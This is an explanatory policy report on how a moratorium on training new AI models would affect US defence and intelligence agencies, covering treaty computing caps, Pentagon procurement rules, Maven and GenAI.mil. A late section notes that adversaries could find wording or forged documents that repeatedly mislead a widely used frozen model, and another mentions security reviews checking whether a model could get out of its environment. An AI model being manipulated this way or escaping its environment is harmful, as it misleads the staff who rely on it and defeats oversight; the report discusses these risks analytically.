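# Military and Intelligence Dependence on New AI Models Under a Training Moratorium

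## What a training moratorium would stop and what armed forces would keep

A training moratorium bars developers from creating more capable AI models but leaves existing models in use. Researchers and legislators have proposed several versions, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. The proposals target commercial laboratories, which now also supply armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the US Department of Defense and other security agencies have reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's model family, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A halt to training would affect these users too, and it is unclear whether they could accept one, especially while a rival kept training.

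The day after a training moratorium began, an intelligence analyst would still have the same search tool, running on the same model and giving answers of the same quality. A cyber unit could still use its model to check code for flaws. Neither would get the next model, which might have read a difficult dialect correctly or found a flaw that the present one always misses.

### Why finished models keep running

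A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then adapts the model to a purpose such as following instructions, writing code or reading military reports. Inference is running the finished model on chips to answer a question, which leaves the weights unchanged.

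A moratorium on training leaves every *fielded model* in place, meaning every model that military or intelligence staff can use in their daily work. A model does not wear out, so an agency with a copy on its own servers can run it for as long as it has chips, electricity and the legal right to do so. An agency that uses the model through a supplier's cloud also needs the supplier to keep the service running.

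Restricting training but not use has a practical advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, argues that inspectors can tell whether somebody is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing one is doing forbidden work. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips connected by very fast links, while chips on slow cables can run a model but are of little use for training one. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that can run it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could keep the option of restraining AI, concludes that never training such a model would be far cheaper.

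The later a moratorium comes, the weaker the assumption that agencies would keep all their existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large training runs, but it attributes much of the likely danger to post-training and inference on models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would also have to control inference if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by running alone. Governments have since shown some willingness to restrict finished models. Harris and Cho write that the US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and lifted them after 18 days.

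### How a tool improves while its model stands still

The analyst's search tool, for example, cuts each report in the archive into passages and indexes them by meaning. When the analyst types a question, the tool fetches the passages that fit best and passes them to the model, which writes an answer with references. A moratorium freezes only the model, which is one part of this system.

The agency can add last night's reports or connect an archive that another office had not shared. The weights do not change, but the answers now contain facts that were not in the training data. This also solves much of the ageing problem, since a model's built-in knowledge ends where its training data ended. Programmers can improve the ranking of passages, link the tool to a map database, or add a check that each reference supports the sentence that cites it. With more computing power for inference, the model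 can read two hundred passages instead of twenty, or draft several answers and compare them. Analysts also learn which questions work and when to distrust a fluent reply.

The Pentagon has put considerable effort into improving its data, computing and technical staff. The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War, and its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) ordered its components to hand over catalogues of their data within 30 days. Any office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. The strategy also promises more computing, from data centres to units in the field, and special pay to attract technical staff. None of these measures requires a new model, although the department also insists on having the newest ones. The strategy supports the claim that there is room for improvement without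 new models, but it gives no figures for the gains from better data or more computing.

Without further training, these methods can improve a model's results only so far. Running a model five times and comparing the answers removes random errors but does little about a mistake the model makes every time. Giving a model a better archive to search does not help if it loses track of long arguments.

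A ceiling on model capability would probably matter more to a cyber unit than to an analyst searching an archive of reports, because the cyber unit's opponents adapt to its tools. Once defenders repair the flaws that today's models can find, the attacker needs a model that can find others. If the attacker's models keep improving, the defender needs better models too.

Administrative steps also delay a model's move from public release to use on a military network. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 and IL7 cover classified data. A model available only at IL5 can't be used for secret reports until somebody installs it at a higher level. Software also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval required to run on a government network. The strategy lists these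 approvals among the "blockers" that slow the department down. Under a moratorium, models released before the halt would still be going through approval, so users on classified networks could keep receiving models that were new to them for some time after training had stopped.

### The rules that decide how hard a halt bears on defence

"Training moratorium" covers rules that differ greatly in severity, and so in their effect on a defence ministry. Most proposals cap the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much, so under that cap an agency could not commission a new model of the same class using that year's methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,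 2026) compares several draft agreements and finds hard limits on training ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the highest limit, a developer could still use about 250 times the computation behind DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model from 2025.

A fixed limit on training computation also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. They propose restricting research as well, including work on better inference algorithms and more efficient chips. This would leave the analyst fewer ways to get better results. Extra inference computing would have to come from more chips of the present kind, and the treaty's governing council could cap how many the factories make. The draft's definition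 of the methods that create frontier models does not cover prompting, and work on particular applications would remain unrestricted, but a new general technique for getting much more out of a frozen model might be restricted.

Post-training matters just as much to the military, because it is how an agency would fit a commercial model to its own material. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and gives it a lower ceiling. Scher and colleagues' limits work out as follows:

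| Computation in one run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Armed forces could still do a lot of training within the 10²² operations allowed without permission. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform that many. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of text. A model with 100 billion weights could therefore take in about 17 billion tokens, enough for a large volume of military reporting. Post-training that teaches new skills by trial and error would reach the limit sooner, because the model has to generate all the attempts as well as learn from them.

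Above 10²² FLOP, an intelligence service would find the conditions hard to accept. The agency would have to report all its training code and data to the treaty's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The Pentagon seems unlikely to agree to this for a model trained on secret reports, so 10²² FLOP is probably the practical limit for training on classified material. The treaty also sets the only hard ceiling on post-training among the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. A moratorium without such a ceiling would let agencies adapt their existing models on a much larger scale, but it would let everyone else do so too.

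A moratorium would not affect most small special-purpose models. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage typically takes far less than 10²² FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues say that their definition of AI should not cover image recognition. They are trying to prevent superintelligence, and their computing limits are the same whether a model serves a hospital or an artillery battery. An air force could train a new target-recognition model every month, even if the treaty prohibited training the next general-purpose assistant.

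The draft has no military exemption, although that would be the simplest way to protect defence. Its technical body may make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, but the United States and China could each veto any of them. An American request for a larger military training run would therefore need Chinese consent. Military data centres would have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces may want no monitoring at all, but still hold that somebody must verify what those chips are doing. Such verification is hard to avoid, because a rival would otherwise assume that forbidden training had moved to unmonitored military sites.

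This objection does not apply to a purely national moratorium, but an exemption for government agencies might achieve less than its drafters hoped, because the Pentagon's strategy relies on models from private companies. An exemption that covered only the agencies' own training runs would permit work that they mostly pay companies to do. Extending it to the companies' training runs would leave little of the moratorium in place.

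### Who stops, and who can check

A one-sided pause binds one country or company while its rivals continue. Anthropic began one in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of six weeks or more very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller-scale research at the company continues, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), so the pause covers only part of the work that leads to a new model.

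A country can also pause alone, as the United States would under Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American halt. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world safer. It recommends that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to verification.

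In a reciprocal pause, rivals agree to stop training at the same time, with or without verification. Without it, military planners on each side must guess whether the other is complying, and cautious planners will assume it is not. With verification, each side can find out, but this requires a register of chips, inspectors in data centres and some monitoring of sites that armed forces would rather keep closed.

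All of these pauses would feel the same at first to an analyst using a search tool, but they differ in whether the analyst's counterpart abroad has a tool that keeps improving. Before deciding whether it could accept a moratorium, a defence ministry would need to know whether its agencies can do their work with frozen models, how far its procurement plans already assume the next ones, and whether a pause lasts when nobody can check on the rival. Most of the public evidence on the first two questions is American. It is much less useful for judging what the Chinese armed forces could accept, though a reciprocal pause would depend on them just as much.

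## The Pentagon's 30-day rule and programmes planned around future models

The Pentagon's most explicit demand for new models is a paragraph headed "AI Model Parity" in the Department of War's strategy of 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its chief AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can be in service within 30 days of their public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for buying models in future. The rule as written could easily be met under a training moratorium, although the two seem incompatible, because the 30 days start only when a model is released.

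### A deadline that starts with a release

If a company releases a model on 1 March, the department has until 31 March to put it into service. If no company releases a model, there is no deadline. After installing the last model released before an American halt, the department could comply for years without receiving another. The rule limits the delay between a model's release and its military use, but does not set a standard for what the model must be able to do.

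The Pentagon might even comply with the 30-day rule better under a moratorium than it does now. Security approvals can take up to 18 months, according to remarks by Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Without new releases, officials could clear the backlog of approvals.

After a year's halt, every general-purpose model in the department would be at least a year old. Hegseth objected to old models because the newest ones were improving so fast, but a year-old model is less of a handicap when nobody has a better one. His objection would still apply in full if China kept training.

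When the department chooses suppliers, the rule favours companies that deliver quickly. A company that paused alone would not deliver late, but it would probably still lose business, because Hegseth wants "the latest and greatest" and a competitor would have it. In a national halt, all American suppliers would stop together, so the department would have to choose on other grounds, such as price or "model objectivity", which Hegseth also made a primary criterion. The deadline doesn't apply to models that a company withholds from the public, however useful they might be to a cyber unit.

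Hegseth's view of risk is harder to reconcile with a moratorium. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that the risks of "not moving fast enough" outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far a system does what people intend, and fear of badly aligned systems is a main reason for proposing a moratorium. Hegseth gives no evidence for his ranking, and relies on the premise that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. A halt by the United States alone would strengthen that premise, but one that also bound its rival would weaken it, because moving slowly is less of a disadvantage when the other side is slow too.

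The strategy also requires programme managers to buy AI systems with documented interfaces, so that another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help. In a planning tool built this way, the department can replace one supplier's language model with another's. Hegseth wants such replacements "at commercial velocity", which presumes a steady supply of new products. If that supply stopped, the tool would still work, and the department could still switch between existing models.

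### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump extended similar aims to the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It replaced NSM-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

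Clause 2(a) directs agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available "without delay". Agencies can do this during a moratorium, because the most advanced models are the best that exist. The clause's stated aim, however, is "technological overmatch", meaning clear superiority over an adversary's technology, and the memorandum's opening section promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". If the United States stopped training while China continued, agencies could fully comply with 2(a) and still lose that advantage.

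The public sometimes gets better models than government staff do, and clause 4(a) gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement to close that gap. A halt would also help, because the public's models would stop improving while the agencies caught up. But if only American companies stopped, the gap might reopen, because members of the public could download newer Chinese models that an American intelligence service would hesitate to use.

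Clause 2(c) protects fielded systems. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which staff depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This guarantee is useful in a period without new models, because an agency that cannot get a successor has more to lose if a supplier switches off the model it has. But the clause does not guarantee new models, so a company could stop training tomorrow and still comply as long as its existing models kept running.

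The clause could still limit how governments enforce a moratorium. A ban on new training runs would not conflict with it, but a remote switch that let a foreign inspector shut down military chips probably would, because an adversary could then prevent the use of a fielded system.

Companies considering a pause of their own might worry more about clause 3(b). It orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2, which include prompt access to frontier models. Crowell & Moring's lawyers read the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company that delays its next model does not obviously fit that description, but the wording is broad enough for a hostile administration to argue that the clause covers it. Agency heads may grant exceptions, but for no more than a year.

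The plans for computing come closest to assuming that training will continue. Clause 4(b) calls for a roadmap within 90 days, which should include high-security computing sites for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, refers to sites that will "run future AI systems". The planners evidently expect successors to today's models. Most of the investment would keep its value without those successors, because existing models could also run on the extra chips.

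Some of the planned computing is for training as well. James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in a talk that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate. How much of this work could continue during a moratorium would depend on the ceiling for post-training.

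None of these orders could legally block a moratorium. The memorandum applies only as far as existing law allows, and the computing sites depend on money from Congress. An Act of Congress that halted training would override both the memorandum and the strategy, and a president who favoured a halt could withdraw them.

### Relative and absolute requirements

Some orders set a relative requirement, which compares what the military has with what somebody else has. Others set an absolute requirement, which is a task that a system must perform, such as detecting a certain share of the vehicles in a satellite image. If existing models can do the task, the programme can go ahead during a halt. Otherwise, it may have to wait for the halt to end, even if every rival has stopped too.

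| Requirement | What it is measured against | Only the United States stops | Rivals stop as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest models within 30 days | Public releases by suppliers | Met once the last release is in service | Met once the last release is in service |
| No gap between staff and public | Models the public can use | Closes, unless the public adopts newer foreign models | Closes as approvals finish |
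| Technological overmatch | Adversaries' technology | Erodes as rivals improve | Depends on who uses existing models better |
| A specified task | The task itself | Depends on existing models and on what can be built around them | Depends on existing models and on what can be built around them |

The 30-day rule and the memorandum's clauses on future models set relative requirements. Any absolute requirements are in the programmes that would use the models.

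### Missile defence and drone swarms

Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with interceptors on the ground and in space, is by far the largest of these programmes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Trump said he expected it to be "fully operational" before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

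The known obstacles have little to do with language models. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that CBO's illustrative design puts 7,800 interceptors in orbit but can engage only 10 targets at once, or 780 interceptors per target. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment, and no AI model can change that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, also found that the agency building the satellites that would track hypersonic missiles had overestimated how ready some critical elements were, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Warns of Technological and Schedule Risks* (2026).

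Money is another problem, because nearly all of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for Golden Dome depends on reconciliation, a separate kind of spending bill. The Pentagon requested about $17 billion through reconciliation and about $400 million in its base budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Golden Dome will certainly need software to track missiles and assign interceptors to them. Engineers would normally build special-purpose programs for this, because it requires fast calculation with radar and infrared data. GovCon Wire's *Golden Dome Update* mentions plans to integrate AI, and a general-purpose model might help commanders compare options or summarise reports. The public documents do not show how large a part such a model would play. CBO estimated the cost of its own design rather than an administration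 proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*, some members of Congress have found the Pentagon's information inadequate. Congress now requires a yearly report describing the architecture.

Each tracking satellite lasts only about five years, according to a separate report by GAO (2026), so the Pentagon will have to replace them regularly. Each replacement is a chance to install better sensors and newly trained detection software, and a moratorium on frontier models would not prevent either.

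Drone swarms also seem to depend mainly on special-purpose software, because the drones must keep flying and coordinating when an enemy jams their links to a distant data centre. In Australia, the American company Shield AI is fitting its Hivemind autonomy software to a family of small attack munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. One version is flying coordinated strikes in simulation ahead of flight tests. The same article describes a wearable drone detector that uses AI to classify radio signals missing from its stored library. Most moratorium proposals would not restrict programs of this size.

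The Pentagon's own swarm project, Swarm Forge, may not belong in the same group. Hegseth's strategy describes it as a competition in which elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Despite the name, the description mentions neither drones nor any performance target. Entrants could use small navigation programs, general-purpose models or both.

### Maven as a long-lived programme with a replaceable model

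The Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, fits the strategy's idea of replaceable components better. The Pentagon launched its forerunner, Project Maven, in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage, a task for image-recognition models. The present system merges intelligence feeds on a shared map, tracks targets, recommends weapons and helps staff draw up courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials also use the system to process about six million pages of text a day. Language models are well suited to reading that much text, and Anthropic's Claude has reportedly done this work. It is unclear from public descriptions which functions would suffer most without a better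 model.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. This status brings a separate line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, does not report whether the department had completed the change.

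The Pentagon has committed itself to the Maven platform for years, but apparently not to any one model. In 2025 the ceiling on its contract with Palantir, which develops Maven, rose from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the contract could lock the department in for a decade if Palantir's product became the main command platform. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes Maven's success partly to its loose structure and wonders whether formal status will stifle innovation. Both concerns are about the software and organisation around the model, and these would matter even more if the model could not improve.

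Palantir's role also makes clause 2(c) of the presidential memorandum harder to apply. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, while Stanley called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Companies that sell software as a service usually operate it themselves and can often withdraw it. The public descriptions do not give the contract terms that determine whether the Pentagon could keep Maven running against Palantir's wishes.

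The military can still get much more out of Maven without a more capable model, by giving more people access and using it for more tasks. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, an increase he attributed to the war with Iran. Until October, only some commands in the Marine Corps could use it, and only over a secret network. A new licence lets the whole service use it on any network a user is authorised to access. Marines have also replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application.

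The war provides imprecise evidence that Maven is already useful. Stanley credits the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He gives no error rate and no estimate of what the same staff would have managed without Maven, so his figure can't be used to measure how much work the AI did, let alone how much a newer model would add.

At the conference Harper reported on, Stanley said that the department was "not good at" understanding its data as a whole, or at linking supply and logistics records for a war lasting months. Mazol complained about a shortage of secure computing, though he was also seeking money for data centres and so had an interest in stressing the problem. Neither complaint is about the quality of current models, which suggests that these officials would still have useful work to do under an early halt.

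### Programmes that might need abilities no model yet has

Agent Network is the project in Hegseth's strategy most likely to benefit from better general-purpose models. It is meant to develop AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The agents would be used to manage battles and support decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

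Hegseth required the intended users of each of his seven lead projects to carry out a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. No project could wait for a later model, so the first version of Agent Network had to rely on models already available. The finished version may need better ones, depending on how independently its agents act. An agent that drafts a plan for an officer to correct can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in one that passes targets directly to weapons. The strategy does not state how much independence the agents should have or how often they may fail, so nobody can tell whether today's models are good enough.

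A second project, Open Arsenal, has a target closer to an absolute one. It is supposed to use technical intelligence, such as the study of captured equipment, to turn "intel into weapons in hours not years". Whether current models could do this depends on what counts as a weapon. A new jamming signal is mostly code, and a model might help a specialist write one in an afternoon. But a new missile needs materials, a production line and flight tests, so even a better model could not produce one in hours, though it would shorten some of the design work. If the Pentagon means physical weapons, a training moratorium is not the main reason the target is out of reach.

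GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes and finds that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The assessed programmes include submarines, tankers, helicopters and missiles. Few of them seem likely to depend on a general-purpose language model, although their designers may use one.

GAO finds that the Pentagon often plans around technology that isn't ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 fast-track programmes, which are meant to take five years, began with immature technologies. GAO recommends that such programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed. A programme that depended on an untrained AI model for its performance would go against this recommendation. The Pentagon has therefore accepted, at least on paper, a principle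 that would make a training moratorium less disruptive, although Hegseth's insistence on speed conflicts with that principle.

The public documents contain no clear example of a programme that would fail without a more capable general-purpose model, but they are too vague to rule one out. The January strategy has a classified annex containing further AI initiatives, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 as well. If the armed forces or intelligence agencies have promised results that only a future model could deliver, the promise would probably be in one of these annexes.

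### Old bombers and adapting enemies

Armed forces have long relied on old designs. The last B-52 bomber was built in 1962, and GAO's list of current programmes includes new engines and a new radar for it. CBO projects that stealthy aircraft will not make up more than half of the American fighter fleet until 2033, fifty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service. If an air force can wait that long for half its fighters to be stealthy, it could presumably use the same language model for a few years.

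The comparison is fair in one respect, because the Air Force keeps the B-52's airframe and replaces the equipment inside it, much as an agency could keep a language model and replace the data and software around it. But the B-52 has lasted partly because its job changed. It can launch missiles from far away and no longer has to fly over the best air defences. A frozen model might likewise stay useful for summarising reports long after it had become too weak for the work that adversaries contest most.

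An opponent can also respond to software much faster than to a bomber. New air defences take years to build, whereas a drone operator can switch radio frequencies overnight. Hegseth had this in mind when he called for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Adapting is expensive even when the equipment is simple. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* warns that defending bases against drones would cost more if the military had to buy new systems every several years. CBO estimates that equipment for a typical base costs about $74 million, plus $5 million or more a year to operate. Replacing all of it every five years would add nearly $15 million a year, roughly quadrupling the annual cost.

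This is a good argument for frequent updates, but many of them, such as retraining a small detector to recognise a new drone or jamming signal, would be legal during a moratorium. The argument is stronger for general-purpose models that an opponent can study. If 100,000 people rely on the same unchanging model, an adversary who finds wording or a type of forged document that misleads it can use the trick repeatedly. Extra checks and human review would catch some of these attempts. Post-training could correct the weakness itself, so a strict ceiling on post-training might hurt the military sooner than the lack of a newer model.

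Such repairs have limits when the opponent's general-purpose model keeps improving. An agency can adjust its model to resist deceptions it has already seen, but an opponent with a stronger model may devise better ones faster than staff can collect examples. The comparison with the B-52 is least reassuring in this case, because the agency has an old design while its rival gets a new one every few months.

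## GenAI.mil and the gap between fielded and frontier models

Most Pentagon staff use today's AI models lightly and with few links to their other software, so the same models could become much more useful to them during a moratorium. The clearest evidence comes from GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's website for giving staff access to commercial AI models. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and it now has roughly 20 times as many users as Maven.

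At first the site offered only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's Gemini. The model answers questions, draws on documents that staff supply and searches Google, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). CDO Magazine (2026) also lists a tool for longer research tasks and a chat history. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. All three are approved at IL5, so they cannot be used with secret reports. This approval concerns the security of the system and its data. It does not show which model is more accurate, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*.

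GenAI.mil is mainly for office work. OpenAI expects staff to use ChatGPT to summarise policy, draft contracts and write internal reports. Officials from both the company and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A model that is good enough to fill in travel forms this year will still be good enough next year, because no adversary is trying to defeat it. Most of the department's AI users therefore do the work that a moratorium would harm least.

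### How many people use it, and how much

Stanley, the department's AI chief, said that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before the rollout, according to MeriTalk. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had reached 1.1 million "unique users" by early February 2026. This running total includes people who tried the site once and never came back. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July. On 31 August, the Department of War still put it at just over 1.7 million.

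The figures from late September count weekly users instead. Stanley cited up to 2 million people a week, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. If both the August total and the September count are right, about 300,000 people joined in little more than three weeks, and nearly everyone who had ever used the platform used it in the same week. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have caused a surge, but a change in how the department counts users would also explain the jump.

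The widely quoted figure of 1.5 million daily GenAI.mil users is almost certainly wrong. In June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform. Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) called them daily users. Later that month, the Department of War said that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the site, so almost all of them would have to log in every day for Constantin's figure to be right.

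The number of prompts, or requests to the model, is a better measure of how much GenAI.mil is used than the number of users. In May, CDO Magazine cited an official count of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or around two a week. Some people surely use the platform far more than that, and many hardly use it at all. Someone who relied on it for their daily work could easily send 44 prompts in a day or two, so most users could do much more with the models they already have.

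### How long models take to arrive

Google has made the fastest known delivery. An unnamed official said the department had recently integrated a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of an August 2026 New York Times article. The official was responding to criticism that the Pentagon moves too slowly. The article does not give the model's version, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

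Grok and ChatGPT took much longer. The department signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025 and aimed to have Grok on the platform in "early 2026", according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI’s Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use* dates the announcement to 22 December. Hegseth announced the plan again at a SpaceX event in January. The department and OpenAI announced ChatGPT's addition in February. In June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's (2026) *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, but it arrived about eight weeks later than expected.

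| Model | Announced | Expected | Available | Wait | Version on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | Same day | 9 December 2025 | None after the announcement | Not named |
| A later Gemini model | No date given | No date given | By August 2026 | Four days after commercial release | Not named |
| Grok for Government | 22 December 2025 | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 252 days after the announcement | Not named |
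| ChatGPT Mil | 9 February 2026 | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days after the announcement | GPT-5.4 Terra |

Only the four-day figure measures *fielding lag*, the time from a model's release to its availability to military users. The waits for Grok and ChatGPT start from an announcement, and a supplier can switch to a newer model while the security work continues. ChatGPT's 203-day wait therefore does not mean the model was 203 days old when it arrived.

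DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work, who said that staff would start with GPT-5.4 Terra and "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra, which this person called the company's latest frontier model. Military users were therefore at least one version behind on the first day. The article does not give a public release date for either version, so the gap cannot be measured in weeks from it.

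Security work explains much of the difference between four days and seven months. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil is "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

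Google had already been through this process when it delivered the later Gemini model, so it could presumably put the new version into a system that officials had approved. If so, most of the delay happens only once for each supplier. ChatGPT now has an approved environment too, so the time OpenAI takes to deliver GPT-5.6 Terra will be a good test of this.

This suggests that under a moratorium, GenAI.mil would soon run out of models new to it. Suppliers already on the platform might deliver their last releases within days or weeks. A company not yet on the platform might need seven or eight months, judging by OpenAI and xAI. Classified networks would take longer to run out of new models. Stanley has said that the department is looking at taking GenAI.mil itself to higher classification levels, according to ExecutiveGov.

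The department could also give GenAI.mil's users another leading model, without anyone training one, by reversing its decision to exclude Anthropic's Claude. Officials said in December 2025 that Claude would join the platform, but a dispute over limits on its military use ended that plan. By October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

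### Why 20 minutes at home can equal four hours at work

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home could do work in 20 minutes on a home computer that would take four hours on government systems. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate. Nobody timed the work, and some of the gap may come from the official using a different model at home.

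The official's explanation was missing features, not the age of the models. GenAI.mil offered no API, an interface that lets other programs send work to the model without a person typing it in. The official also could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox.

Suppose an officer writes a weekly report from 60 emails and three databases. Finding the material and pasting it into the chat window takes three hours, and working with the model on the text takes one. A model that wrote a perfect draft at once would save at most an hour. Connecting the current model to the inbox and databases could save most of the other three. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any task that consists mainly of moving material between programs.

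The complaint about agents is harder to reconcile with the official figures. Stanley said at the end of June that GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents, according to ExecutiveGov, and the department sends teams to teach sailors how to build them. People probably mean different things by "agent". Some of these agents may be little more than saved instructions for a repeated task, such as checking a contract against a list. The official seems to have wanted agents that could act in other programs, which would be difficult without an API.

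Suppliers are working on the missing connections. In October, Google previewed a version of Gemini for federal, state and local governments with ready-made links to software officials often use, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*. The Pentagon could add similar links to GenAI.mil during a moratorium.

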